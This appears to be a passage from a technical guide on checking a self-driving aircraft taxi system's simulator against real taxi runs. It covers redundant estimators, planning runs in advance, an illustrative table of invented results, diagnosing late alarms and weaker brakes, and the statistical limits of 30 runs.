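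To guard against wrong estimates, the flight management system must announce a failure when all three estimates disagree for ten cycles in a row. If we assume a speed of 60 m/s and ten cycles a second, the aircraft would travel 60 m in that time. If we assume one cycle a second, it would travel 600 m. If the three networks share training data, they may make the same mistake and agree, and the system would then not announce a failure. A closed-loop test should therefore test both the same error in all three networks and different errors in each.

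### Repeating chosen runs on the real vehicle

A team can check its simulator by repeating a small set of scenarios on the real vehicle. It might choose ten baseline runs, ten that need an intervention and ten safe ones that could cause a false alarm. Some should be easy and others close to the boundary between safe and unsafe, where small errors in the simulator change the outcome.

Before the vehicle moves, the team should choose the runs, record the simulated outcome and alarm time for each, and decide how large a difference between simulated and real results it will accept. Otherwise it may be tempted to drop awkward runs or explain away differences afterwards. The simulation and the vehicle must use the same version of the software.

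In the baseline runs, a safety driver or pilot protects the vehicle. For dangerous runs, the team can use soft targets or treat a painted line on a wide apron as the runway edge. Repeating each run a few times shows how much the real results vary when nothing is changed.

The table shows what four taxi runs might reveal, with the edge 8 m from the centreline (the figures are invented).

| Run | In simulation | On the real aircraft | Likely explanation |
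|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline, clear morning | Stays within 0.4 m, no alarm | Stays within 0.5 m, no alarm | Good agreement |
| Safe, shadow across the line | No alarm | Alarm after 6.0 s | The simulated shadow is too simple |
| Intervention at 10 m/s | Alarm after 2.1 s, stops at 7.2 m | Alarm after 2.2 s, stops at 8.1 m | The real brakes are weaker |
| Intervention at 5 m/s, low sun | Alarm after 3.0 s, stops at 7.1 m | Alarm after 3.9 s, stops at 7.6 m | The monitor reacts later to real images |

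In the last run, the aircraft stays on the runway both times, so comparing only the outcomes would not reveal the late alarm. At 10 m/s, the aircraft would move almost 0.8 m further sideways in the extra 0.9 seconds. The team should compare each delay with the time left before the recoverability horizon, since a half-second delay matters far more when only a second remains.

To test an explanation, the team can run the monitor on a computer with the real camera recording as input. If the monitor raises the alarm at the same moment as it did on the aircraft, the difference comes from the images, not from the onboard computer's timing. The team can also rerun the simulation with the measured braking force. If the simulated aircraft now stops at 8.1 m, the brake model was probably the main problem.

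If all 30 runs agree and are reasonably independent, the team can be 95 per cent confident that fewer than about 10 per cent of similar runs would disagree. The runs provide little evidence about kinds of scenario not among the 30, such as taxiing in snow.

When the team corrects the simulator, it needs new physical runs to check the correction and has to rescore the earlier simulated tests. With the weaker brakes, every halt that began at 10 m/s with 4.7 to 5.4 m left to stop changes from a successful intervention to one that came too late.
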